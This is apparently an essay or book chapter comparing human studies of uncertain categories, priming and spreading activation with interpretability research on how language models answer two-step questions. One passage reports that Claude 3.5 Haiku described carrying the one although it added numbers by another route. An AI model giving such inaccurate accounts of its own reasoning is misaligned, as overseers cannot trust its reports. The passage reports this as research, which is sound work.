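### Predicting from an uncertain category

The most detailed evidence on best guesses comes from experiments in which people predict a feature of an object without being sure what kind of object it is. In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people geometric figures that several children had supposedly drawn. Participants learned one feature of a new figure, such as its shading, predicted another, such as its shape, and rated how likely their prediction was to be right. In one condition, the drawings of the child less likely to have drawn the new figure made the predicted shape more probable, and in the other they made no difference. The ratings were no higher in the first condition, which suggests that people ignored the less likely child.

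The absence of a difference is weak evidence, because an insensitive experiment would give the same result. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, therefore introduced displays in which each individual answer reveals how many children the person considered. Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012), in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, used a particularly clear version. Lindsey and Monique have each made ten drawings, seven of them empty outlines, so a new empty outline is equally likely to be by either child. Lindsey has drawn six circles and four hearts. Monique has drawn four hearts too, and more triangles than hearts. Someone who settles on Lindsey should predict a circle, and someone who settles on Monique should predict a triangle. But the probability of a heart is

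$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$$

and no other shape gets above 0.35. The heart is the best prediction although it is neither child's favourite, so it plays a part similar to the euro's in the currency example.

Participants knew they were guessing. They put the probability that they had chosen the right child at 50.5% on average, and at exactly 50% in three-quarters of cases. Even so, they gave the answer that takes both children into account only 48% of the time, about as often as in displays where one child was clearly more likely (47%). Otherwise they always gave the favourite shape of the child they had named. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the upper child, so the arbitrary layout determined the first step, and the second step followed from it.

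People probably combine the categories even less than 48% of the time. In a control experiment, Murphy and colleagues changed the less likely child's drawings so that they no longer supported the "combined" answer. People still gave that answer 12% of the time, through miscounting or inattention, compared with 35% in ordinary displays. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of responses come from combining categories. People also differ a good deal. In an earlier experiment, seven of 47 participants consistently combined the categories and 22 consistently used one.

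People may reach some of these answers without considering which child drew what. They could count all the empty outlines, six hearts and four circles, and say "heart". *Category vs. Object Knowledge in Category-based Induction* (Murphy and Ross, 2010) contrasts such predictions, which use an object's own features, with predictions based on its category. Counting can't explain the findings from stories, though. In one story, an unknown man is most likely an estate agent but might be a burglar or, in another version, a cable repairman. Readers then judge how likely he is to pay attention to how sturdy the doors are. A burglar would care more about this than a repairman would, but in most conditions it made no difference to the ratings which of the two he might be. *Category-based predictions* (Ross and Murphy) reports that people relied on one category even when the story emphasised the uncertainty.

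### One possibility at a time

These findings fit the psychologist Jonathan Evans's singularity principle, which is that people consider one hypothetical possibility at a time unless a hint, a failure to reach an answer or something similar prompts them to consider another. A puzzle from Keith Stanovich shows how strong the tendency is. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of the people tested in Stanovich's laboratory said that one can't tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people don't try both cases, even though each is easy to work out.

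The principle describes a default that a small change to the question can overcome. In the drawings task, people normally name the child who most likely drew the new figure, and give a probability for that child only. Murphy and colleagues got combined answers 34% of the time with these instructions, and 69% of the time when participants had to write down a probability for every child. Telling people the probabilities didn't make combined answers more common. Those who read that a figure was, say, 67% likely to be by Jordan and 33% by Adam gave the combined answer 32% of the time, compared with 47% under the normal instructions, a difference that could be due to chance.

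Murphy and colleagues conclude that people combine categories when both are in working memory during the prediction, and that working out a probability themselves keeps a category in working memory. On this account, the arithmetic isn't the obstacle. Some people also think that settling on one category is correct. When the researchers asked participants to choose the best strategy, 18 chose relying on the most likely category, 14 chose using several, and four chose ignoring the categories and using only the given feature. The singularity principle may therefore describe both a limit on what comes to mind and a mistaken belief about how to reason.

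### Catching a shape and saying where it will go

People do much better when they have to act quickly. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction*, taught students four categories of moving shapes. A square had a two-thirds chance of being in Category 1, where half the squares moved towards 1 o'clock and half towards 5 o'clock. Otherwise it was in Category 2, where every square moved towards 1 o'clock for half of the students and towards 5 o'clock for the other half.

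One group then played a game in which they had to catch each shape with the mouse cursor. The shapes moved too fast to chase, so players had to place the cursor in advance, and its position served as their prediction. The researchers measured how far it was from 3 o'clock, the midpoint between the two directions, and counted a shift towards Category 2's direction as positive. Someone who considers only Category 1 should average 0°. For someone who weighs both categories, 1 o'clock has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, so the average position should be

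$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 60° + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-60°) = 20°$$

A second group answered in words. They named the square's most likely category, rated its probability, and then gave the square's most likely direction as a time on a clock face, all without time pressure. In *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, Chen, Ross and Murphy (2016) later taught students similar categories but measured only where they looked. The students had to report whether the stripes on a shape had changed while it was behind a screen, and their gaze just before it came back into view showed where they expected it to appear.

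| Task | Average shift towards the less likely category's direction |
|---|---|
| Catching, shape visible for 0.8 seconds beforehand | 16.8° |
| Catching, shape visible for 2 seconds beforehand | 6.4° |
| Answering in words, all trials | −4.6° |
| Answering in words, after naming the likelier category | −32.5° |
| Looking, no question about the category | 7.5° |
| Looking, after naming the likelier category | 1.0° |
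| Looking, after naming the less likely category | 13.0° |

The shifts in the first and fifth rows are clearly different from zero, and the one in the second row is not quite statistically significant. The gaze shifts are small partly because people didn't move their eyes far in this task. Even for shapes that could go in only one direction, their gaze moved an average of 13.7° of the 60° needed.

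The strongly negative result for verbal answers is odd. People who had just placed a square in Category 1 tended to say 5 o'clock, apparently because that direction distinguished Category 1 from Category 2. But 5 o'clock was no more common than 1 o'clock within Category 1, and it was less common overall.

The difference between catching and answering in words holds within individuals. When 34 students did both tasks in one session, 18 shifted towards the less likely category's direction when catching and away from it when answering in words. The order of the tasks made no difference. People who learned the categories without being told about them still failed to combine them when answering in words.

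Naming a category seems to be much of the reason people settle on one possibility. In the eye-movement study, the last two rows differ from the fifth only in that people were asked for the category first. After naming a category, people looked roughly where that category alone would send the shape, although they had received no new information. The difference between the two average positions after naming is only marginally significant, so this result needs a larger experiment. But Chen and colleagues point to a similar effect in perception. People who first decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a mark, and then estimate its exact direction, seem to disregard directions that conflict with their decision.

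### Two meanings, or one after the other

Listeners also seem to keep several meanings of an ambiguous word available for a fraction of a second. In 1979, David Swinney played people passages containing ambiguous words such as "bugs", which can mean insects or hidden microphones. Just after the ambiguous word, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the listeners had to decide whether it was a real word. They recognized both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word such as "sew", even if the passage had just mentioned spiders and roaches. When the letters appeared three syllables later, only "ant" was still recognized faster.

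Swinney's experiment is structured like a two-step question, because the sound of "bugs" leads to two meanings and each meaning leads to a further word. Listeners seem to follow both routes briefly before settling on one meaning.

People show a similar pattern when they hear a word that starts like another. In 1998, Allopenna, Magnuson and Tanenhaus tracked people's eyes as they heard an instruction to pick up a beaker, while the screen also showed a picture of a beetle. While the two words still sounded alike, people looked at the beetle about as much as at the beaker. As they heard more of the word, they stopped looking at the beetle.

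Both studies average over many trials, so several candidates can appear to have been active at once when there was only one at a time. A listener can look at only one picture at a time, so equal looking at the beaker and the beetle could come from considering one word on half the trials and the other word on the rest. The catching game has the same problem. Of its 42 players, 29 mostly went to one of the two possible directions on a given trial, and only 13 usually waited in between. Going to 1 o'clock on two-thirds of trials and 5 o'clock on the others gives the same average of 20° as always waiting at the best position in between. The gaze data are better evidence that people combine possibilities within a trial, because most looks fell between the midpoint and the direction that Category 2 favoured.

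Even within a single trial, two possibilities may alternate. In 2020, Kay and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, as rats ran towards a fork in a maze. Some cells fire for a path to the left and others for a path to the right. The activity switched back and forth between the two paths, often on successive cycles of a rhythm that repeats about eight times a second. A measurement that averaged over one second would have made both paths seem active at once. Swinney's listeners took several hundred milliseconds to respond, so his experiment can't rule out alternation at this speed. Recordings from rats can't settle whether human word meanings also alternate.

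All the country scores in a logit-lens reading of a network come from a single vector, so this ambiguity in time doesn't arise. If the UK, France and Spain all score highly, they are present together. Averaging over prompts is still a problem for Shalev and colleagues' rank orders.

### Which human processes resemble a network that holds a distribution

People's deliberate verbal answers don't match the distributional strategy well. Most people name a category and then reason as if it were correct, which is the "one intermediate answer" strategy with a wrong estimate of certainty. The minority who combine categories may come closer to the distributional strategy, but they probably do so by considering each category in turn, with effort. Nothing suggests that a forward pass works that way.

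Quick catching and looking are a much better match. In these tasks, a less likely first step changes the final response, and people needn't be aware of it. When students in a separate experiment were asked where they would look to do the stripes task best, they chose places within 10° of the midpoint 84% of the time, but only 25% of looks fell there when people actually did the task. The human evidence is stronger than the network evidence in one respect. Chen and colleagues changed only the less likely category and found that the response moved, whereas nobody has yet reported changing only a runner-up country in a network answering a currency question.

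The two tasks call for different kinds of response, though. People can hold a cursor between 1 o'clock and 5 o'clock, which is a sensible way to catch a square that might go either way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks had different goals, since the verbal task asked for the most likely direction and nobody had ever seen a square move towards 3 o'clock. This can't be the whole explanation, because a person who combined the categories to find the most likely direction should have said 1 o'clock, and people didn't favour it. Still, the cleanest human evidence for combining possibilities comes from movements, which can be blended, while a two-hop question needs one definite word, such as "pound" or "euro", with no answer in between.

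People may not keep a full probability distribution when making quick perceptual judgements either. Schütt, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Point Estimate Observers*, note that considering every possible state of the world quickly becomes intractable, and that people's perceptual decisions sometimes depart from this ideal. They propose that an observer keeps only the single best explanation for each possible response. In the currency example, such an observer would keep the UK (0.40) for the pound and France (0.35) for the euro, drop Spain, and answer "pound". The observer would keep two countries but give the same answer as someone who had considered only one. Finding several active candidates in a brain or a network therefore doesn't show that it adds up the probabilities of all of them.

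The two meanings in Swinney's experiment also resemble the network's candidates in that they appear without any instruction to consider alternatives. The experiment doesn't show whether each meaning's strength is proportional to its likelihood, or whether the meaning that isn't selected affects what the listener finally understands.

No study seems to have given people and a language model the same uncertain two-step problem. The drawings task is easy to describe in words, but a model could count the empty hearts without considering the children. The story about the man who might be a burglar avoids counting, but the word "burglar" is itself associated with doors and locks. A better version would describe the man without naming either occupation, and change details that affect only the less likely one. People and the model could then rate his interest in the doors, once immediately and once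 after naming his most likely occupation. If the less likely occupation stops affecting both sets of ratings after the other is named, people and the model share a tendency to commit to what they have just said. If it does not affect the model's ratings even before then, the model has behaved like most of Murphy and Ross's readers.

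## Spreading activation, and what separates association from inference

A reader who decides that a man might be a burglar, and then that he would care about door locks, may have inferred the second thought from the first, or the word "burglar" may simply have brought locks to mind. The same doubt applies to a network that goes from "Texas" to "Austin". Spreading activation, the best-known theory of how one idea brings up another, is a good starting point for working out how much of a two-step answer association could supply by itself.

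### How activation spreads

In Collins and Loftus's version of the theory, labels on the links record the relations between concepts. One link from "canary" marks it as a kind of bird, and another marks it as yellow. Activation follows every link, whatever its label. Koriat (1981) summarises the usual assumption that activation weakens gradually as it moves away from the original concept. If activation from two concepts meets and the combined level passes a threshold, a second process checks whether the relations along the path between them fit the question.

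John Anderson turned the idea into arithmetic. ACT-R, his computer model of human thinking, stores whole facts as well as concepts, and the ACT-R (2005) tutorial shows how to calculate the activation of a fact $i$:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

$B_i$ is the fact's base level, which is higher if the person has used the fact often or recently. The sum runs over the cues the person has in mind. $W_j$ is the attention cue $j$ receives, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its link to the fact, which is zero if the fact doesn't contain the cue. $S$ is a constant, and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts that contain the cue, plus one.

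Suppose someone knows one fact about Dallas, three about Texas and four about capitals, so that the fans are 2, 4 and 5. Let $S$ be 3, and let the person divide attention equally between two cues, so that each $W_j$ is 0.5. With "Texas" and "capital" in mind, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas gets

$$0.2 + 0.5(3 - \ln 4) + 0.5(3 - \ln 5) = 0.2 + 0.807 + 0.695 = 1.70$$

The table gives the results for four of the person's facts, using invented base levels. The last column gives the results after the person learns four more facts about Texas.

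| Fact | Base level | Cues: Dallas, capital | Cues: Texas, capital | Texas, capital, after four more Texas facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Texas | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Houston is in Texas | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Austin is the capital of Texas | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| Sacramento is the capital of California | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cues in the third column come from the Dallas question, and they favour Sacramento over Austin. The Austin fact doesn't mention Dallas, and in this equation activation travels only from a cue to the facts that contain it. To answer correctly, the person has to retrieve "Dallas is in Texas", bring Texas to mind as a new cue, and then retrieve again. ACT-R uses if–then rules to move things in and out of mind in this way. In Collins and Loftus's theory, activation can cross several links, so Austin would get some from Dallas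 through Texas even if the person never thought of Texas.

The last column illustrates the fan effect. As the person learns more about Texas, each Texas fact gets a smaller share of the activation from Texas, and the Austin fact drops from 1.70 to 1.36. ACT-R makes retrieval time proportional to $e^{-A}$, so this drop makes retrieval about 41% slower. Anderson demonstrated the effect in 1974 by having people memorise sentences that placed characters in locations. People took longer to recognise a sentence if they had learned more sentences about the same character or location.

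Both parts of the equation are open to dispute. In *Interaction of Dual Primes in Lexical Decision*, Sungaila showed people two words together, then a third, and the effects of the first two did not sum as a simple network model predicts. In *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, Kwok, West and Kelly applied Anderson's model to logical inference in three experiments, and their results left it unclear which memories the fan should include. For a lifelong Texan, it matters a great deal whether the fan of "Texas" includes everything they know about the state or only what they learned recently.

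A transformer can't show the fan effect in its response time, since every forward pass goes through the same number of layers. A direction in the residual stream also doesn't get weaker when many later components read it. Storing many facts about Texas could still lower the score of the right answer if the facts interfere with one another. This interference would be hard to detect by comparing Texas with a more obscure place, because the training text also mentions Texas more often, which should make each fact about it easier to retrieve.

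### From lion to stripes

People recognise "tiger" as a word faster after seeing "lion" than after seeing "radio". This is semantic priming, and spreading activation is the usual explanation for it. Mediated priming is the version that most resembles a two-hop question. In mediated priming, "lion" speeds up the response to "stripes". Lions have no stripes, but the two words are linked through "tiger", which never appears on the screen.

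In 1986, Balota and Lorch found mediated priming when people read the second word aloud. They began speaking about 17 milliseconds sooner after "lion" than after an unrelated word, compared with 26 milliseconds when the two words were directly related. But the effect didn't appear in lexical decisions, the word-or-not judgements that Swinney's listeners made. One suggested explanation is that people speed up this judgement by checking whether the two items go together. "Lion" and "stripes" don't seem to, which pushes people towards answering "not a word" and cancels the benefit of priming.

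McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested this by removing the directly related pairs from the list, so that people had no obvious relations to look for. Mediated priming was 2 milliseconds when the list included direct pairs and 21 milliseconds when it didn't. It also appeared in lists with direct pairs, at about 10 milliseconds, when people had to judge every word as it came, which hid the pairing. McNamara later found a similar effect with two unstated linking words, from "mane" to "stripes" through "lion" and "tiger".

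McKoon and Ratcliff objected in 1992 that "lion" and "stripes" might have a weak direct relation that the usual association tests miss. They chose pairs such as "deer" and "grain", which had no direct or mediated association in those tests, and found as much priming as for pairs like "lion" and "stripes". A similar suspicion about networks is that they get from "banana" to "y" through word statistics, without using yellow. Against this objection, Balota and Lorch had asked people to rate how closely the words in each pair were associated, and the ratings were unrelated to the amount of priming. Hayes and Bissett (1998) taught people made-up words, pairing one word with a second and, separately, with a third. The second word then primed the third, though the two had never appeared together. This isn't decisive either, because participants could have connected the words deliberately during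 training. Nobody can swap "tiger" for another concept in a person's head to test whether the priming of "stripes" depends on it.

I think mediated priming is still good evidence that an unmentioned middle concept can affect a response without any intention to reason. But the effect is a small boost to a word that the experimenter supplies. "Lion" presumably also activates Africa and zoos, and nothing in the task requires the person to prefer the path to stripes.

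### Priming in language models

Language models also show priming-like patterns. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in Meaning Is a Stronger Predictor of Semantic Activation in GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 word pairs from human lexical decision experiments. As in people, activation was higher for "lime" and "lemon" than for "sour" and "lemon" or for unrelated pairs such as "tourist" and "lemon". However, overlap in meaning predicted GPT-3's activation better than how often the words occur together, and more so than in people.

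A model could learn this from word sequences because "lime" and "lemon" can fill the same gap in many sentences without appearing side by side, and representing them similarly helps to predict words. The result also makes the comparison with spreading activation less direct. In some theories of human memory, "lime" primes "lemon" because the two concepts share features, such as being sour and growing on trees. Part of the pattern for "lemon" is then already active, and no activation has to travel along a link. Overlapping vectors would produce the same effect. In people, Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, in *Predicting semantic priming at the item level*, found support for both explanations across 300 word pairs, but not for a measure of similarity derived from text. Mediated priming would be a better test of models, because lions and stripes have few features in common.

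In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney had two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 write out links among 4,988 words, under various settings, to make 32 networks. He counted the fewest links between each pair of words and compared this distance with the response times of 512 people. In all 32 networks, people responded more slowly when the words were further apart. The smaller model's networks predicted the times better, although about a quarter of its links involved words outside the original 4,988, compared with 6% for the larger model. The networks record what Gemini writes about words, so they don't show that activation spreads along similar links inside it.

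Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how well such behaviour reflects a model's hidden states. They gave eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks using 5,000 common nouns. In free association, the model produced five words for each cue. In forced choice, it picked the two words most related to the cue from a list of 16. The researchers calculated the similarity of each pair of nouns from the model's responses and again from its hidden states, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

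Free association is a standard way of mapping human memory, so the low figure is a reason for caution when comparing models with people. The researchers attribute it to the task, because open-ended answers are spread across a huge vocabulary and two cues seldom get the same responses. A model whose free associations differ from people's might therefore organise the words in a similar way internally. However, the study compares each model only with itself, and its correlations don't show that the hidden similarities cause the responses.

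### Following one relation and ignoring the rest

Texas is linked to Austin, Houston, oil and cowboys. Activation spreads along every link and reaches all of them, but the second half of the Dallas question requires only the capital. In Collins and Loftus's theory, a separate process checks the path. In ACT-R, a request for a memory can specify the kind of fact it needs, and activation then ranks only the facts that match. Both theories therefore use a mechanism other than spreading activation to select the relation.

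The best evidence that networks can do this comes from an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wrote several prompts about France, including ones that asked for its capital, language and continent, and replaced the France direction with the China direction in the same way each time. The model's answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. A full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The answer that matched the new concept ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

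The same change to a hidden state can have different effects depending on the relation the prompt requires. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens reading. The model may process small numbers somewhere else, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture. The failures therefore don't show that the model uses no general method in those cases, but we can't generalise the successes to all concepts.

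The Spanish passages described earlier gave a similar result. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro.

These results are hard to explain if activating China simply activates everything related to it, but easier to explain if activation from two sources adds up. "China" and "capital" both point to Beijing, just as "China" and "continent" both point to Asia, so a network could answer correctly by finding the word most strongly associated with both cues. Ruling this out requires questions that use the same words but put the relations in a different order. The mother of George VI's daughter was Elizabeth Bowes-Lyon, while the daughter of George VI's mother was Princess Mary. Adding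 up activation from "mother", "daughter" and "George VI" gives the same total for both questions, so a model that reliably answers many such pairs must keep track of which relation applies to what.

There is also some evidence about how a network could represent a relation. The same paper recounts that Hernandez and colleagues derived a separate linear map for each relation, so that the map for "plays the instrument" turns a representation of Miles Davis into "trumpet". The matrix $Q_2$ in Shalev and colleagues' account also depends on the relation and not on the subject. Such a map serves the same purpose as a labelled link, but it applies to many subjects.

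### What makes a transition an inference

A process that follows the right relation may still not be an inference. Paul Boghossian (2014), in *What is inference?*, argues that it must also meet the "taking condition", which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. He gives the example of a habitually depressed person who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then always thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the person hasn't inferred it, because they don't regard having fun as evidence of suffering.

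If Boghossian is right, swaps can't show that a network infers. They show that "Texas" helps to cause "Austin", but removing the depressed person's thought about fun would also remove the thought about suffering, even though the person didn't infer one from the other. If asked, a model will output that it took its premises to support its conclusion, but it produces that explanation in later forward passes, and the explanation may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the one.

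The taking condition has a well-known difficulty. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, then the thinker must still get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion. That looks like another inference, which would need another act of taking, and so on. Lewis Carroll described a regress of this kind in 1895. Boghossian responds by treating inference as following a rule, and allows that rule-following may be too basic to analyse. This stops the regress, but makes it hard to say what to look for in a network. He is also concerned with reasoning that a person does, not with processes in parts of the mind that the person is unaware of, so he could reasonably say that a forward pass isn't the right kind of thing to assess.

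Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, require less of inference. They hold that its core is a transition between representations that have parts, as sentences do, under a built-in rule that responds to how the parts fit together. For example, a system with the right rule would go from "P and Q" to "P" whatever P and Q were about. The system needn't have any belief about the rule, and they argue that following it already amounts to an implicit form of taking. They reserve a richer kind of inference for transitions that the thinker is disposed to endorse. An association, such as the one between salt and pepper, has no such structure. Thinking of salt makes one think of pepper, but doesn't lead to any conclusion about pepper.

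Whether a network meets this standard depends on how its hidden layers represent "Texas". A J-lens reading is a list of active words, and adding word directions together doesn't record who did what to whom. The directions for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum whether the dog or the man does the biting. If the network had only this sum, its processing would be closer to association. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state. The rest could encode how the words relate to each other. The network also keeps a separate vector for each token position. Correct answers to both George VI questions would suggest that it represents this structure somewhere.

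Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish the rule from the representations it applies to, which is hard to do in a network because the weights hold both general procedures and particular facts. When the model goes from "Texas" to "Austin", the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas may exist only as the tendency to make that transition, and never as a representation that a rule could act on. One can then describe this step as a very specific rule, or as an association that works only when the question asks for a capital. The swaps between countries fit either description, since the model could have learned a separate transition for each country. A general rule should also work for a country the model first learns about in the prompt.

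Cameron Buckner sets a still weaker requirement in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019). He argues that animals without language can make rational inferences by judging how similar a situation is to ones they know, without representing a rule or being able to state their reasons. But the judgement must respond to the features that make up the animal's reason for acting, and those features must reliably predict what will happen in its environment. Networks fit this account fairly well, because training rewards them for picking up features that predict what comes next, and swaps show that their answers can depend on those features.

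Buckner can also explain, without appealing to taking, what is wrong with the depressed person's train of thought. Having fun isn't a guide to the amount of suffering in the world. But some shortcuts also qualify as inferences on his account. Suppose a network learns that people with Spanish-sounding names often come from countries that use the peso, and answers the currency question on that basis. The pattern is real, so its answer might count as a fallible inference, but only as a one-step inference from the name to the currency, not the two-step inference through the country that the question invites.

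Buckner's argument is about agents that act, though, and part of his case is that animals can have some control over these judgements, for instance by holding back when they are unsure. A language model can express doubt by giving a high score to the first word of "I don't know". Whether this counts as control depends on whether the doubt comes from the process that produced the candidates or is only a phrase the model has learned to use with certain kinds of question.

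## The order in which the steps are computed

If a network infers "Austin" from "Texas", it has to reach "Texas" first. In a forward pass, this means at an earlier layer, whereas for a person it means at an earlier time. Several experiments have measured this order in networks, and their results don't all agree.

### The route from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features in a forward pass strengthen or weaken which others. They merged features with related meanings into groups. In the graph, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, while the word "capital" separately activates a group that favours naming a capital. These two groups then jointly activate "say Austin". So "Texas" has to come before "say Austin", but the preference for naming a capital doesn't have to come after "Texas".

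The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers checked it by inhibiting each group in the real one. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and made the model name the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. If the answer came only from a stored association between the whole phrase and "Austin", we wouldn't expect to be able to disrupt one half of the question without the other.

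To produce "Sacramento", the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland. This changed the answer, so the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" wasn't strong enough to keep "Austin" as the top answer once the Texas features were replaced. Swapping in a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the second step is partly specialised for states.

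### When the first step comes too late

Earlier evidence for ordered steps was less direct. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It tested how often recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly during the longer prompt made a model's predictions for the two prompts more alike, as should happen if the model uses its own intermediate answer. The test can show that the second step depends on the first, but it doesn't locate either step in the network.

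Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the steps in *Hopping Too Late*. In one of their questions, which asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions of this type and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

To read the hidden layers, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe one of its own hidden states. They ran the question and copied the vector at one token and one layer. They then ran a second prompt, which lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each and ends with a placeholder, "x". At one layer of this prompt, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the copied one and let the model continue the text. If it named and described John Lennon, they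 counted him as decodable from the original vector. They tried every pairing of a layer from the question with a layer from the second prompt, and generated three continuations for each pair.

The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became decodable, for questions the models answered correctly. "At the subject" means at the last token of the subject, which is "Imagine" in the example.

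| Model | Layers in total | Intermediate answer, at the subject | Intermediate answer, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

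In all six models, the intermediate answer appears at the subject several layers before the final answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers resolve the first step at the subject, the middle layers pass the result to the last token, and later layers resolve the second step there. At the last token itself, however, the final answer appears before the intermediate one in three of the models. Each average covers only the questions where decoding worked, and those questions differ from column to column, so small gaps between the averages may mean little.

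The researchers then looked at questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. Their explanation is that the network may complete the first step too late, after the layers where the second fact is available. If the fact about Lennon's wife is available only in layers 8 to 12, the network can use it after identifying Lennon at layer 6, but not at layer 14. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer did appear later when the model failed, at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so a late first step is probably only one cause of failure.

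Back-patching tests the idea by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and letting the forward pass continue from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. However, Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, so a few corrections may be due to chance. The result is still good evidence that these models often had the knowledge they needed but no suitable layers left in which to use it.

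### Changing a step at different depths

Swapping intermediate answers tests order more directly, because researchers can make the swaps at different depths. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these swaps redirected the final answer in 54% to 70% of two-hop prompts, depending on the model. However, the "spider" direction might already contain a trace of "8", and the "ant" direction a trace of "6". The swap would then insert the new answer directly, without a second step.

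To check this, the researchers also swapped the final answers, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If swapping the intermediate answer worked through a hidden trace of the final answer, both swaps should work at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which is expected if later layers look up the number of legs after the network has identified the animal. The comparison covers only successful swaps in Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show the order of the steps in prompts where the swap failed.

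The researchers also represented each intermediate answer without using the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split this average into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts. The J-space component accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of prompts, and in 6% when the researchers held the intermediate answer's J-space component fixed. The second step thus seems to use the first step's result mainly in a form the model could name.

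In a longer example, Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the intermediate answers are 21 and 42. With the layers renumbered from 0 to 100, none of the three values appears in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise together in the rankings until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. The value 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed the order by replacing activations at different depths and finding that the same depths affected the result.

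The values 21, 42 and 49 could rise in rank together even if the model doesn't work on all three at once. A hidden state that favours numbers in general would rank them above most words in the vocabulary, along with many irrelevant numbers. The later separation of the three values is more informative because it follows the order of the calculation.

### Final answers that appear first

Liu and colleagues report the opposite order in longer questions. They applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops where the model recalled each individual fact and answered the whole question correctly. They use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the final answer becomes decodable at the last token before an intermediate answer becomes decodable at the subject. The table shows the average first layer at which each answer became decodable, before the researchers filtered out noisy readings.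 A two-hop question has only one intermediate answer.

| Model and hops | Questions | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Last intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3, two | 609 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
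| Llama 3, three | 330 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, four | 275 | 5.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

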